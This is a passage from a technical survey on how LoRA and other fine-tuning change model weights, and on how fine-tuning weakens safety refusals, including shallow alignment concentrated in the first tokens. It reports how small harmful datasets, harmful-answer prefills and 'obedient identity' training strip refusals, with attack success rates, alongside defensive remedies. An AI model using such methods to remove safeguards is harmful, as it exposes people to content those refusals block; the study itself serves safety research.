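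Intruders matter because they are linked to forgetting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa at rank 8 with various learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pre-training text, but no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even at equal task accuracy, but caused more at high learning rates.

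They then shrank the leading intruder in each matrix of a finished model. In Llama-2-7B, trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing these intruders to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered task accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking original singular vectors of similar size made forgetting worse. This control is weak because those vectors carry what the model learned in pre-training, so shrinking them would be expected to increase forgetting. The interventions by Xie and Alanwar are stronger evidence. When they held the size of the update equal, forgetting came from the layers whose change had crossed the threshold.

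Neither experiment measured the Hessian. An intruder could do more damage than the rest of the update because it lies in a steep direction of the pre-training loss, or because it is the largest piece of the update. Both explanations are consistent with the quadratic formula.

LoRA's advantage also disappeared when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster than under full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Even when each update is low in rank, their sum can be large and need not be low in rank.

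### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) describes when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. The lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately for each setting. On instruction and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA lowered the loss as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank runs kept pace at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, apparently because the added matrices had run out of capacity.

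LoRA also gave worse results when it adapted only the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had done, than when it adapted the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. This was true even when the number of trained weights was about the same, with attention at rank 256 and the feed-forward layers at rank 128. In some settings, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning.

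These results concern how well a model learns the new task, so they don't contradict the work on intruder dimensions, where models with equal accuracy on the new task had forgotten different amounts.

In reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely, even rank one was enough. Thinking Machines Lab had expected this from an estimate of how much information the rewards contain. Supervised training provides information with every token of an example, whereas a right-or-wrong reward provides about one bit for a whole answer. In one experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which yields at most about 320,000 bits. Rank-one LoRA on the 8-billion-weight Llama model trains 3 million parameters, which is ample capacity for that much information. The estimate explains why a small update can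 be enough, but it doesn't predict where in weight space the update will lie.

### Where reinforcement learning moves the weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that, across seven algorithms and ten models, reinforcement learning changed only a fraction of the weights, in some cases as little as 5%. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more, except when models were trained on their own answers, filtered for quality, which also produced sparse changes. The source of the answers may therefore matter more than the type of algorithm.

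Sparsity is yet another property that differs from low rank. The identity matrix has full rank, although almost all of its entries are zero.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with a stricter test of whether a stored weight had changed. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example in mathematics or coding. This training left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

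Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Adding 0.001 to a weight near 0.6 leaves the stored number unchanged because neighbouring values there are about 0.004 apart, whereas the same addition changes a weight near 0.01, where they are about 0.00006 apart. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They conclude that training does tend to change certain weights, and that rounding exaggerates this tendency. Five runs from the same starting model, on different data, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer's query matrix, the overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance.

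They then asked how these weights relate to the principal directions. They rebuilt each matrix from its leading singular components and labelled the largest entries of the result "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed these less often than expected by chance. Rounding could also produce some of this pattern, because principal weights tend to be large and rounding is most likely to erase changes to large weights. The overlap between changed weights and principal weights fell further when the analysis excluded principal weights that were small in the original matrix, which rounding would also cause.

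In another comparison, which depends less on rounding, reinforcement learning barely changed the singular values or rotated the leading singular vectors, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed both considerably. But the updates also differ in size, and a smaller update rotates singular vectors less, whatever its direction. *GRRR* (2026) found that the supervised stage accounted for nearly all of the total change in models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

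Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation based on curvature. Reinforcement learning keeps each new model's outputs close to the previous model's, and the Fisher matrix determines how much a step in each direction changes them. If a step may change the outputs by at most 0.005, it can have length 1 in a direction with a Fisher eigenvalue of 0.01, but only 0.01 where the eigenvalue is 100. They argue that this limit steers training away from steep directions and into flat ones. The limit does rule out long steps in steep directions, but training will use the flat ones only if the reward's gradient also points there.

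The experiments did not test this account directly. Zhu and colleagues thought measuring curvature would take too much computation in models that write long answers, so they used principal weights instead. They justified this choice with earlier work in which altering those weights sharply damaged reasoning. That makes a link between principal weights and curvature plausible, but the linear layer above shows that principal and steep directions can differ completely.

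One experiment tested whether the structure of the pre-trained model determines where changes occur by rotating the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B without changing the model's outputs. The overlap between the weights that changed in this run and those that changed in a normal run fell to chance in the rotated layers and stayed high elsewhere. The pattern of changes therefore depends on the coordinates used to write the weight matrices. This is little evidence about curvature, because such a rotation changes the coordinates of the Hessian's eigenvectors but not its eigenvalues.

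Experiments that restricted training give stronger support for a practical difference. When reinforcement learning updated only small or non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, a model reached about the same accuracy as with full training. Training only the principal half of the weights worked worst. PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts A and B from the principal directions, did not clearly improve on ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. This fits the claim that principal directions are steep. It also fits the finding in *Learning Rate Matters* that PiSSA starts with higher curvature in A and B than ordinary LoRA does. That higher curvature could come from the size of PiSSA's starting matrices.

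The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is less clear than Zhu and colleagues suggest. They describe supervised training as targeting principal weights, but the supervised LoRA update that Hu and colleagues examined in GPT-3 mostly missed the principal directions. Intruder dimensions are also nearly perpendicular to those directions by definition. The choice between LoRA and full training seems to affect whether an update follows the principal directions, as does the choice between supervision and reward.

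Curvature along a chosen direction can be measured during reinforcement learning. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) studied a model trained first on mathematics and then on question answering. The researchers kept a selected 9.8% of the weight change from the second stage and compared gradients of the mathematics objective at two nearby points along that direction. The curvature was about four to seven times that along two random control directions. Its absolute value halved when they changed the distance between the points, so the ratio is more reliable. Measuring curvature similarly along the updates from supervised and reinforcement learning would test the curvature explanation without relying on principal weights.

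## How much fine-tuning weakens refusals

Most of the experiments so far measured loss, accuracy or general knowledge, but a geometric account of safety has to explain changes in refusals. By 2023, researchers had shown that short fine-tuning runs, including LoRA runs, could remove a model's safeguards. Newer measurements also show that a small share of harmful data can remove most refusals. With benign data, the results range from severe damage to slight improvement, depending on the model, the training settings and the test.

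### Harmful and benign data

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two small chat models with ordinary LoRA and tested them on 100 harmful requests. After training on 5,000 benign instruction examples, Llama-3.2-3B refused 95% of the requests, up from 82%, and Qwen3-4B refused 99%, down from 100%. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, the models refused only 4% and 6%, respectively. The method and the number of examples were the same in both cases, so the harmful examples almost certainly caused the drop.

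The rise from 82% to 95% is about three times the standard error for samples of this size, so it is probably not due to chance. Tests this small are still imprecise. In another experiment in the survey, the same unmodified Llama model refused 74% of a set of 50 harmful requests.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found the opposite effect with similar benign data. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on two general instruction datasets, repeated each run with five random seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. The share fulfilled rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset, then stayed high or rose further over five passes through the data.

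Alpaca, one of the two datasets, was also the benign data in the survey. Fraser and colleagues used a version without safety-related questions. If the survey's version still contained such questions, with cautious answers, those examples could have acted as extra safety training. The models and tests also differed, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain.

Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on the same questions with answers that Llama had written. The damage was far smaller, and with one dataset the model became slightly safer after the first pass. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the new content rather than from running LoRA. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so they probably produce smaller gradients and move the weights less, but Fraser and colleagues did not measure the weight change.

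GPT-4o-mini became less harmful when researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. They suspect that the company adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning, which would hide the effect of the training itself.

Even data meant to improve safety can weaken refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three chat models with LoRA on about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, paired with safe responses from OpenAI's o1-mini. They tested the models on 3,150 other prompts. Averaged over several seeds, Gemma-2-2B's attack success rate rose from 5.0% to 19.7%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 5.7% to 8.6%. The change in Llama-3-8B was not statistically significant.

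About a third of o1-mini's responses were careful discussions of sensitive topics rather than plain refusals. Training without these discussions did less damage, and two of the models ended up safer than they were before training. The original training had also lowered all three models' scores on school mathematics by 5 to 8 percentage points.

### Learning rate, task and length of training

*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained three chat models with LoRA on seven benign tasks, at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate weakened safety more in all three models and on most tasks. It also usually gave better task accuracy, so someone who tunes for accuracy alone may unknowingly choose the more damaging rate.

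The result fits the quadratic account of forgetting, because a higher learning rate usually moves the weights further. It is equally consistent with safety having no steep directions of its own.

No task was consistently the most dangerous. At the higher rate, Llama-3-8B's attack success rate, averaged over three tests, was 14% after training on translation and 31% after training on school mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same mathematics problems gave the lowest rate of the seven tasks, 16%, and a harder set of mathematics problems gave the highest, 21%. Mistral-7B's rate ranged from 68% to 90%, but it was already weak before fine-tuning, when it answered 65.5% of the harmful requests on one of the three tests, compared with 12.75% for Llama and 9.5% for Qwen.

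A small addition to the data could matter more than the choice of task. When Zhang and colleagues mixed in 1% random examples from a public safety dataset, Llama's average attack success rate over the seven tasks rose from 20% to 59%. Using random examples from a different safety dataset instead lowered the rate to 7.5%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the first dataset contains many poor examples.

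The length of training also matters. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers often choose the length and other settings arbitrarily. They propose choosing these settings by accuracy on the task, as a practitioner would, and then measuring safety. They trained four chat models with LoRA on four tasks with checkable answers and kept the most accurate version of each. The table gives the percentage of responses to 1,840 unsafe requests that an automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, flagged as harmful.

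| Model | Before | School mathematics | Science problems with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Except on multiple-choice science, the safety of the two larger models changed by less than 3 percentage points, and Qwen3-4B became much safer. Accuracy rose in every case, often by a lot. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 46% to 68%.

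Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy kept improving, so a short run can look more damaging than a complete one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers, and Fraser and colleagues saw no recovery in their five-pass runs.

Two studies that fine-tuned models on school mathematics got very different results. In *DataRx*, Llama-3-8B answered 31% of harmful requests, whereas here Llama Guard flagged only 6.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses. Both studies used LoRA, the same collection of problems and the same judge, but the model versions, test requests and length of training differed. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

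### What the safety scores measure

The two largest increases in the table, for the Qwen models on multiple-choice science, are partly measurement error. These models had learned to answer with a single letter, and often did so even in response to unsafe requests. Llama Guard flagged many of these letters as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard counted a loss of capability as a loss of safety. They recommend measuring the coherence of responses as well as their harmfulness.

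The choice of test can even reverse a result. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was clearly safer than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another. The result also depends on what the judge is asked. When Llama-3.2-1B trained on general instructions, the share of harmful responses fell between the first and fifth passes, while the share of requests it complied with rose overall. These measures can differ because a model can respond to an unsafe request without giving any harmful help. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a model answered a request for insults with a harmless remark about the economy, and their judge counted this as compliance.

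Some judges are more reliable. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels for the multilingual responses with people's labels on a sample of 300. The labels differed by 4.6%, and GPT-4o was stricter than the people.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the most harmful result of deliberately modifying a model, but counted a result only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some models scored as harmful although they had lost much of the ability that would make their answers useful. Even with the limit, at least one kind of modification raised the harm score of each of 21 open models above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Increases in this score correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety tests, so two models may rank differently on different tests.

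Randomness also makes the results less certain. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests after the same training, depending on the random seed. Their Llama models were also more harmful on average when they sampled words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can keep its average loss on safe responses within a set limit and still get worse on a substantial share of prompts. For example, the average can stay level if the model becomes slightly more likely to refuse 80 requests and much less likely to refuse 20 others.

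### LoRA against full fine-tuning

*The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) argues that low-rank methods such as LoRA preserve safety because they freeze the original weights, and calls them mandatory for companies in regulated industries. Its main evidence is that a small Qwen model scored 0% on SVAMP, a set of math word problems, after full fine-tuning. SVAMP does not test refusals. Freezing the original weights also does not protect safety by itself, because the model still uses the change learned in fine-tuning.

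A low-rank change can greatly strengthen or weaken refusals. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA taught reasoning models to refuse about as well as full fine-tuning did, with less loss of reasoning ability. In the survey's runs with 5% harmful data, LoRA removed refusals almost completely.

Springer and colleagues compared the two methods on seven datasets. The table gives the harmfulness scores for 520 harmful requests, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

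| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Benign: dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Benign: 100 random instruction examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Benign: 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Seemingly benign: 100 selected instruction examples | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
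| Seemingly benign: risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Seemingly benign: bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Harmful: 100 explicit examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The selected examples come from the same harmless instruction dataset as the random ones. Earlier researchers had picked them because they were likely to damage another model's safety.

The average would be 3.63 if about 66% of responses scored 5 and the rest scored 1, so it does not mean that the typical response was moderately harmful.

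Explicitly harmful data gave the highest score in every column. The effects of the other datasets varied much more with the model and training method. With LoRA, 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63 and left LLaMA's unchanged. The 100 selected examples barely affected LLaMA's score with LoRA (1.18), but raised it to 3.70 with full fine-tuning. The same examples greatly raised Qwen's score with both methods. Two of LLaMA's LoRA scores fell slightly, from 1.11 before training to 1.10, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

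LoRA had the worse score in 6 of the 14 comparisons, including 5 of the 6 that used bad advice or explicitly harmful data. With the other four datasets, LoRA had the better score in 7 of 8 comparisons.

This pattern may come from the training settings rather than low rank. For each model, Springer and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, but they ran LoRA for three passes through the data and full fine-tuning for one. Thinking Machines Lab had found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times that for full fine-tuning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) used the same ratio when training models to refuse, and notes that LoRA often learns slowly if the rate is too low. LLaMA's rate was also half of Qwen's.

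LLaMA may therefore have learned very little from LoRA training on the benign data. The table doesn't include accuracy on the training tasks, so a score of 1.10 could mean that LoRA protected the refusals or that the model hardly changed. A low learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because LoRA training on risky financial advice raised the same model's score to 4.71.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows that an unsuitable learning rate can easily distort such a comparison. The study trained models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 random seeds per method, and its first comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning was inconclusive. With a learning rate chosen separately for each method, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, and the two were statistically equivalent to within one percentage point. LoRA's results also varied much less between seeds.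 The experiment measured how well the models learned a new task, not whether they kept their refusals.

Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of LoRA and full fine-tuning on refusals more fairly by training Gemma-2-2B on the o1-mini responses with a different learning rate for each method. The attack success rate was 21.6% after LoRA and 19.8% after full fine-tuning. Repeated LoRA runs averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the small gap is weak evidence of a difference between the methods. The result covers one small model and one unusual dataset.

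Low rank therefore doesn't reliably protect refusals or endanger them. LoRA often damages refusals less than full fine-tuning does when the data is benign, perhaps because it sometimes changes the model less, but with harmful data it can remove them just as thoroughly. We would expect this from the example of the linear layer, where changes of equal rank did very different amounts of damage.

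## Shallow alignment: safety that rests on the first few tokens

In some of these experiments, 100 training examples were enough to undo most of a model's refusals. One explanation is based on the model's output rather than its weights. A language model produces an answer one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the choice of the first few tokens, which they call shallow safety alignment. If they are right, further training needs to change only those tokens to bring harmful answers back.

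### How an opening decides the rest

Refusals tend to start the same way. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To test how much these phrases matter, Qi and colleagues forced the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, to start their answers with a refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

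| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

In ordinary text, people who start by refusing rarely go on to comply, and the base models had learned this pattern. Safety training can therefore look successful even if it only teaches a model to begin its response with a refusal.

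The reverse also holds. When the researchers started Llama-2-7B-Chat's answer with the first five tokens of a harmful one, the model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, harmful answers become very rare. But anything that supplies the first token, such as an attack, an unlucky random choice or further training, makes them likely again.

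### Change by token position

Qi and colleagues also compared the safety-trained and base models directly. They took a harmful answer y to each request x and computed, at every position t,

D_t = KL( p_safe(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_base(· | x, y_<t) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the two models' next-token predictions differ after both have read the same request and the same start of the answer. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much larger at the first few positions than at later ones.

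The divergence measures how much the predictions differ, not whether the difference makes the model safer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead measures how much safety training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. At positions 20 to 100, the average drop was 3.3 with a baseline method and 9.0 with a staged method. If these are natural logarithms, even the baseline made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely. Safety training can therefore affect tokens well past the opening, and the size of the effect depends on the method.

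Training concentrates on the opening for at least two reasons. People who write example answers don't write ones that start with harmful advice and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation, so training rarely penalizes it for one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason based on gradients. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient of that token's loss with respect to the model's output scores has a length between 1 − p and √2(1 − p). The length is therefore at least 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01, and at most about 0.014 for one with a probability of 0.99. A base model gives the first word of a refusal a low probability, but given that word, it gives the rest a high probability, so the later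 tokens provide little to learn from. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model is nearly certain of each later token, training leaves its predictions for those tokens almost unchanged.

Real models are less certain. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At that probability, the average gradient per token is at least 0.5, more than a third of the maximum. A refusal also has many more late tokens than early ones. The mechanism probably contributes to shallow alignment, but the measured probabilities are too low for the theorem to explain it fully. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) similarly attributes shallow alignment to gradients that weaken with position, and treats the later positions as incompletely trained.

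### Where fine-tuning acts

Further training also has its largest effect at the start of the answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and tracked the loss, the gradient and the change in predictions at each token position. All three were largest over the first few tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two fine-tuning steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

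Fine-tuning on benign data gave a similar pattern for a different reason. Chat models learn to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples in many datasets start directly with the answer. The first token therefore has a high loss and a large gradient. Qi and colleagues suggest that the resulting large updates also disturb the openings of refusals. The attack success rate was close to its final level after only ten steps, which fits this explanation. When the model was fine-tuned on dialogue summaries, the rate was 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% after more than 600. With a database task, it was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end.

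### Two remedies

Qi and colleagues' first remedy was to train the model to recover from a harmful opening. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the refusal directly followed the request. In the other half, it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so the model learned to stop partway through and refuse. They also trained on ordinary instructions with the model's own answers, which helped preserve its other abilities.

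This training lowered the attack success rate from 42.1% to 2.8% when the answer started with five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. It also helped against attacks that don't supply the start of the answer. For example, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request succeeded 18.4% of the time on HEx-PHI, down from 36.5%. The model's general abilities hardly changed.

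The protection depended on how many harmful tokens the training examples contained. When they contained at most five, the model's rate of unsafe responses was 3.0% after five harmful tokens but 41.8% after 40. When they contained up to 100, the rate was still only 6.7% after 160.

The second remedy limits how much fine-tuning can change the first tokens. It multiplies the ordinary gradient at position t by

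w_t = 2σ(β_t Δ_t)

where σ is the logistic function, Δ_t is the log-probability of the training token under the original model minus its log-probability under the current one, and β_t sets the strength of the limit. At the start, Δ_t is 0 and the weight is 1. Once training has made a token ten times as likely, the weight is 0.02 for β = 2 but 0.89 for β = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

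They combined this limit with warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The table shows the separate effect of each on the attack success rate (in per cent) for Llama-2-7B-Chat. "Obedient identity" means training the model to describe itself as an absolutely obedient agent.

| Training data | Ordinary | Ordinary, warm-up | Limited | Limited, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
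| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Obedient identity | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database task | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Warm-up alone removed nearly all of the damage from training on dialogue summaries, and adding the limit helped little. When the training data contained harmful examples, warm-up alone did nothing, and it was the limit that reduced the damage. This supports the idea that a few large early steps cause much of the harm from benign data, so some reported cases of such harm may be due to an abrupt start to training rather than the data.

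To check whether position matters, the researchers also used the same β at every token. A weak limit of 0.1 left the rate at 86.2% after training on harmful examples. A strong limit of 2 kept it at 0.5%, but the model could no longer learn school mathematics. A limit of 0.5 gave a rate of 7.2% and mathematics accuracy of 34.8%, compared with 4.6% and 37.4% for the position-dependent limit. Concentrating the limit on the first tokens therefore helped, but a uniform limit of 0.5 came fairly close.

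### Does deeper training last?

The model trained on recoveries also kept its refusals somewhat better under further training. After ordinary fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate was 55.2%, compared with 88.9% without the recovery training. After ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the rates were 2.1% and 23.4%, but with warm-up this difference shrank to about three percentage points.

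Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, got a much less encouraging result. They tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that had been given the same kind of recovery training. After a harmful opening of 100 tokens, it refused to continue about 90% of the time. Just 50 steps of LoRA training on the Alpaca instruction data reduced that rate to 10%.

The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. Qi and colleagues tested whether the model refused a plain harmful request, while Zhang and colleagues tested whether it could recover 100 tokens into a harmful answer. Recovery training may give the model's ability to refuse some protection, even though its ability to recover disappears quickly.

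Safety training that extends past the first few tokens can also leave a model vulnerable later in the same answer. Lyu and colleagues inserted short harmful passages into the middle of refusals. With a 25-token passage, Llama-2-7B-Chat given more ordinary refusal training went on to produce harmful content in 76.6% of cases. Recovery training lowered this to 18.4%, and training on such insertions lowered it to 2.7%. They conclude that a model must learn to turn away from harmful content wherever it begins, not just near the start, though their figures show that recovery training already achieves much of the reduction.

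Safety training can also be deep in the sense that it starts earlier in a model's development. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that models given safety training from pre-training onwards became only marginally less safe after fine-tuning on school mathematics. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models whose last stretch of pre-training used either web text or safety data. After identical later training on pairs of better and worse answers, the models trained on safety data had lost fewer refusals on all three benchmarks. Early safety training seems to last longer, but this could be because of the amount or timing of the safety data rather than the number of tokens it affects.

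### A fragile path to the output

*When Safety Routing Breaks* connects these observations to weight geometry. It proposes that a model recognises harmful requests in its middle layers, and that its last layers turn this recognition into a refusal. In this account, fine-tuning breaks that last step but leaves the recognition intact.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in its original chat version and after extra training on 256 or about 10,000 refusals. The extra training lowered the attack success rate on HEx-PHI to 0%. Full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples then raised it to between 59.6% and 85.7%. Choosing the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety still left the rate above 50%, so the loss of safety does not require unusual data.

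The researchers measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher matrix, computed for each module in each layer on 100 harmful prompts with refusals as the target answers. Extra safety training had lowered this value by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the output part of the last feed-forward layer. For a science question task, the same measure rose only 1.2-fold.

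The empirical Fisher uses fixed target answers, so it can make a change in behaviour look like a change in curvature. Suppose a single score z controls whether a model refuses, with probability p, or complies. With refusal as the target, the empirical Fisher for z is (1 − p)², while the true Fisher, which measures the curvature, is p(1 − p). If fine-tuning lowers p from 0.99 to 0.2, the empirical Fisher rises 6,400-fold and the true Fisher 16-fold. If p falls to 0.001, the empirical Fisher is close to its maximum, but the true Fisher is lower than at the start.

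Much of the 11.2-fold rise could therefore just reflect that the model had stopped refusing. The science task would show a smaller rise because accuracy on it fell far less. This explanation doesn't cover why the middle layers became flatter, so where the change occurred may still be informative.

The researchers also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the point where the answer begins. Copying those after the last layer restored 96.9% of the model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones. But the activations after the last layer determine the next token almost directly, so copying them should restore the preference wherever in the model the damage occurred.

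Other evidence comes from how easily refusals return. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the attack success rate on one fine-tuned Llama model from 59.6% to 2.1%, and ten safety examples lowered it to 0%. The researchers infer that the safety-relevant representations had survived fine-tuning. The phrase's effect is weak evidence for this, because refusal openings also made base models mostly harmless, even though those models had no safety training. *Any-Depth Alignment* provides stronger evidence. After 1,000 steps of benign fine-tuning, a simple classifier reading Gemma's internal activations still detected more than 99% of harmful answers while the model was generating them.

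### Small and large fine-tuning sets

*When Safety Routing Breaks* also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with ASAM, an adaptive form of sharpness-aware minimisation. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent after training on 100 and 5,000 Alpaca examples.

| Model and extra safety examples | Full, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 | ASAM, 100 | ASAM, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
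| Llama, none | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 63.3 | 68.5 |
| Llama, 256 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 | 77.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama, 10,000 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 | 42.1 | 49.4 |
| Qwen, none | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 32.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen, 256 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 | 18.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 | 24.5 | 34.2 |

The researchers say that fine-tuning on small datasets makes refusals collapse suddenly, and that LoRA and ASAM reduce the collapse by keeping the output layers from becoming sharp. On larger datasets, they say, gradual changes add up and overwhelm this protection. The pattern is clear for LoRA, whose rate rose in all six rows but always stayed below that of full fine-tuning. ASAM protected much less, especially for Llama.

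These are measurements of behaviour, so they don't show that lower sharpness is the cause. LoRA may have changed the model less. It took only about 20 steps on the 100 examples, at four times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, whereas Thinking Machines Lab had found that LoRA works best at about ten times that rate. The original Llama's score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell from 68.6% to 68.2% with LoRA and to 55.0% with full fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the score was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Full fine-tuning was harsh enough to damage much more than safety, which may help explain why these losses exceed those in most other studies of benign data.

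### From shared openings to weight directions

Shallow safety is a property of a model's outputs and concentration in a few weight directions is a property of its parameters, so either can occur without the other. A network could make one harmful word less likely at every position in an answer by lowering a single output bias, which is one weight direction. Another network could store a separate weight for the first token of its reply to each of 1,000 requests. Its safety would be as shallow as possible but would depend on 1,000 directions.

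Shared openings could still link the two. In one linear layer, at one token position, the gradient from example i is δᵢaᵢᵀ, where aᵢ is the layer's input and δᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The overlap between the gradients from two examples is

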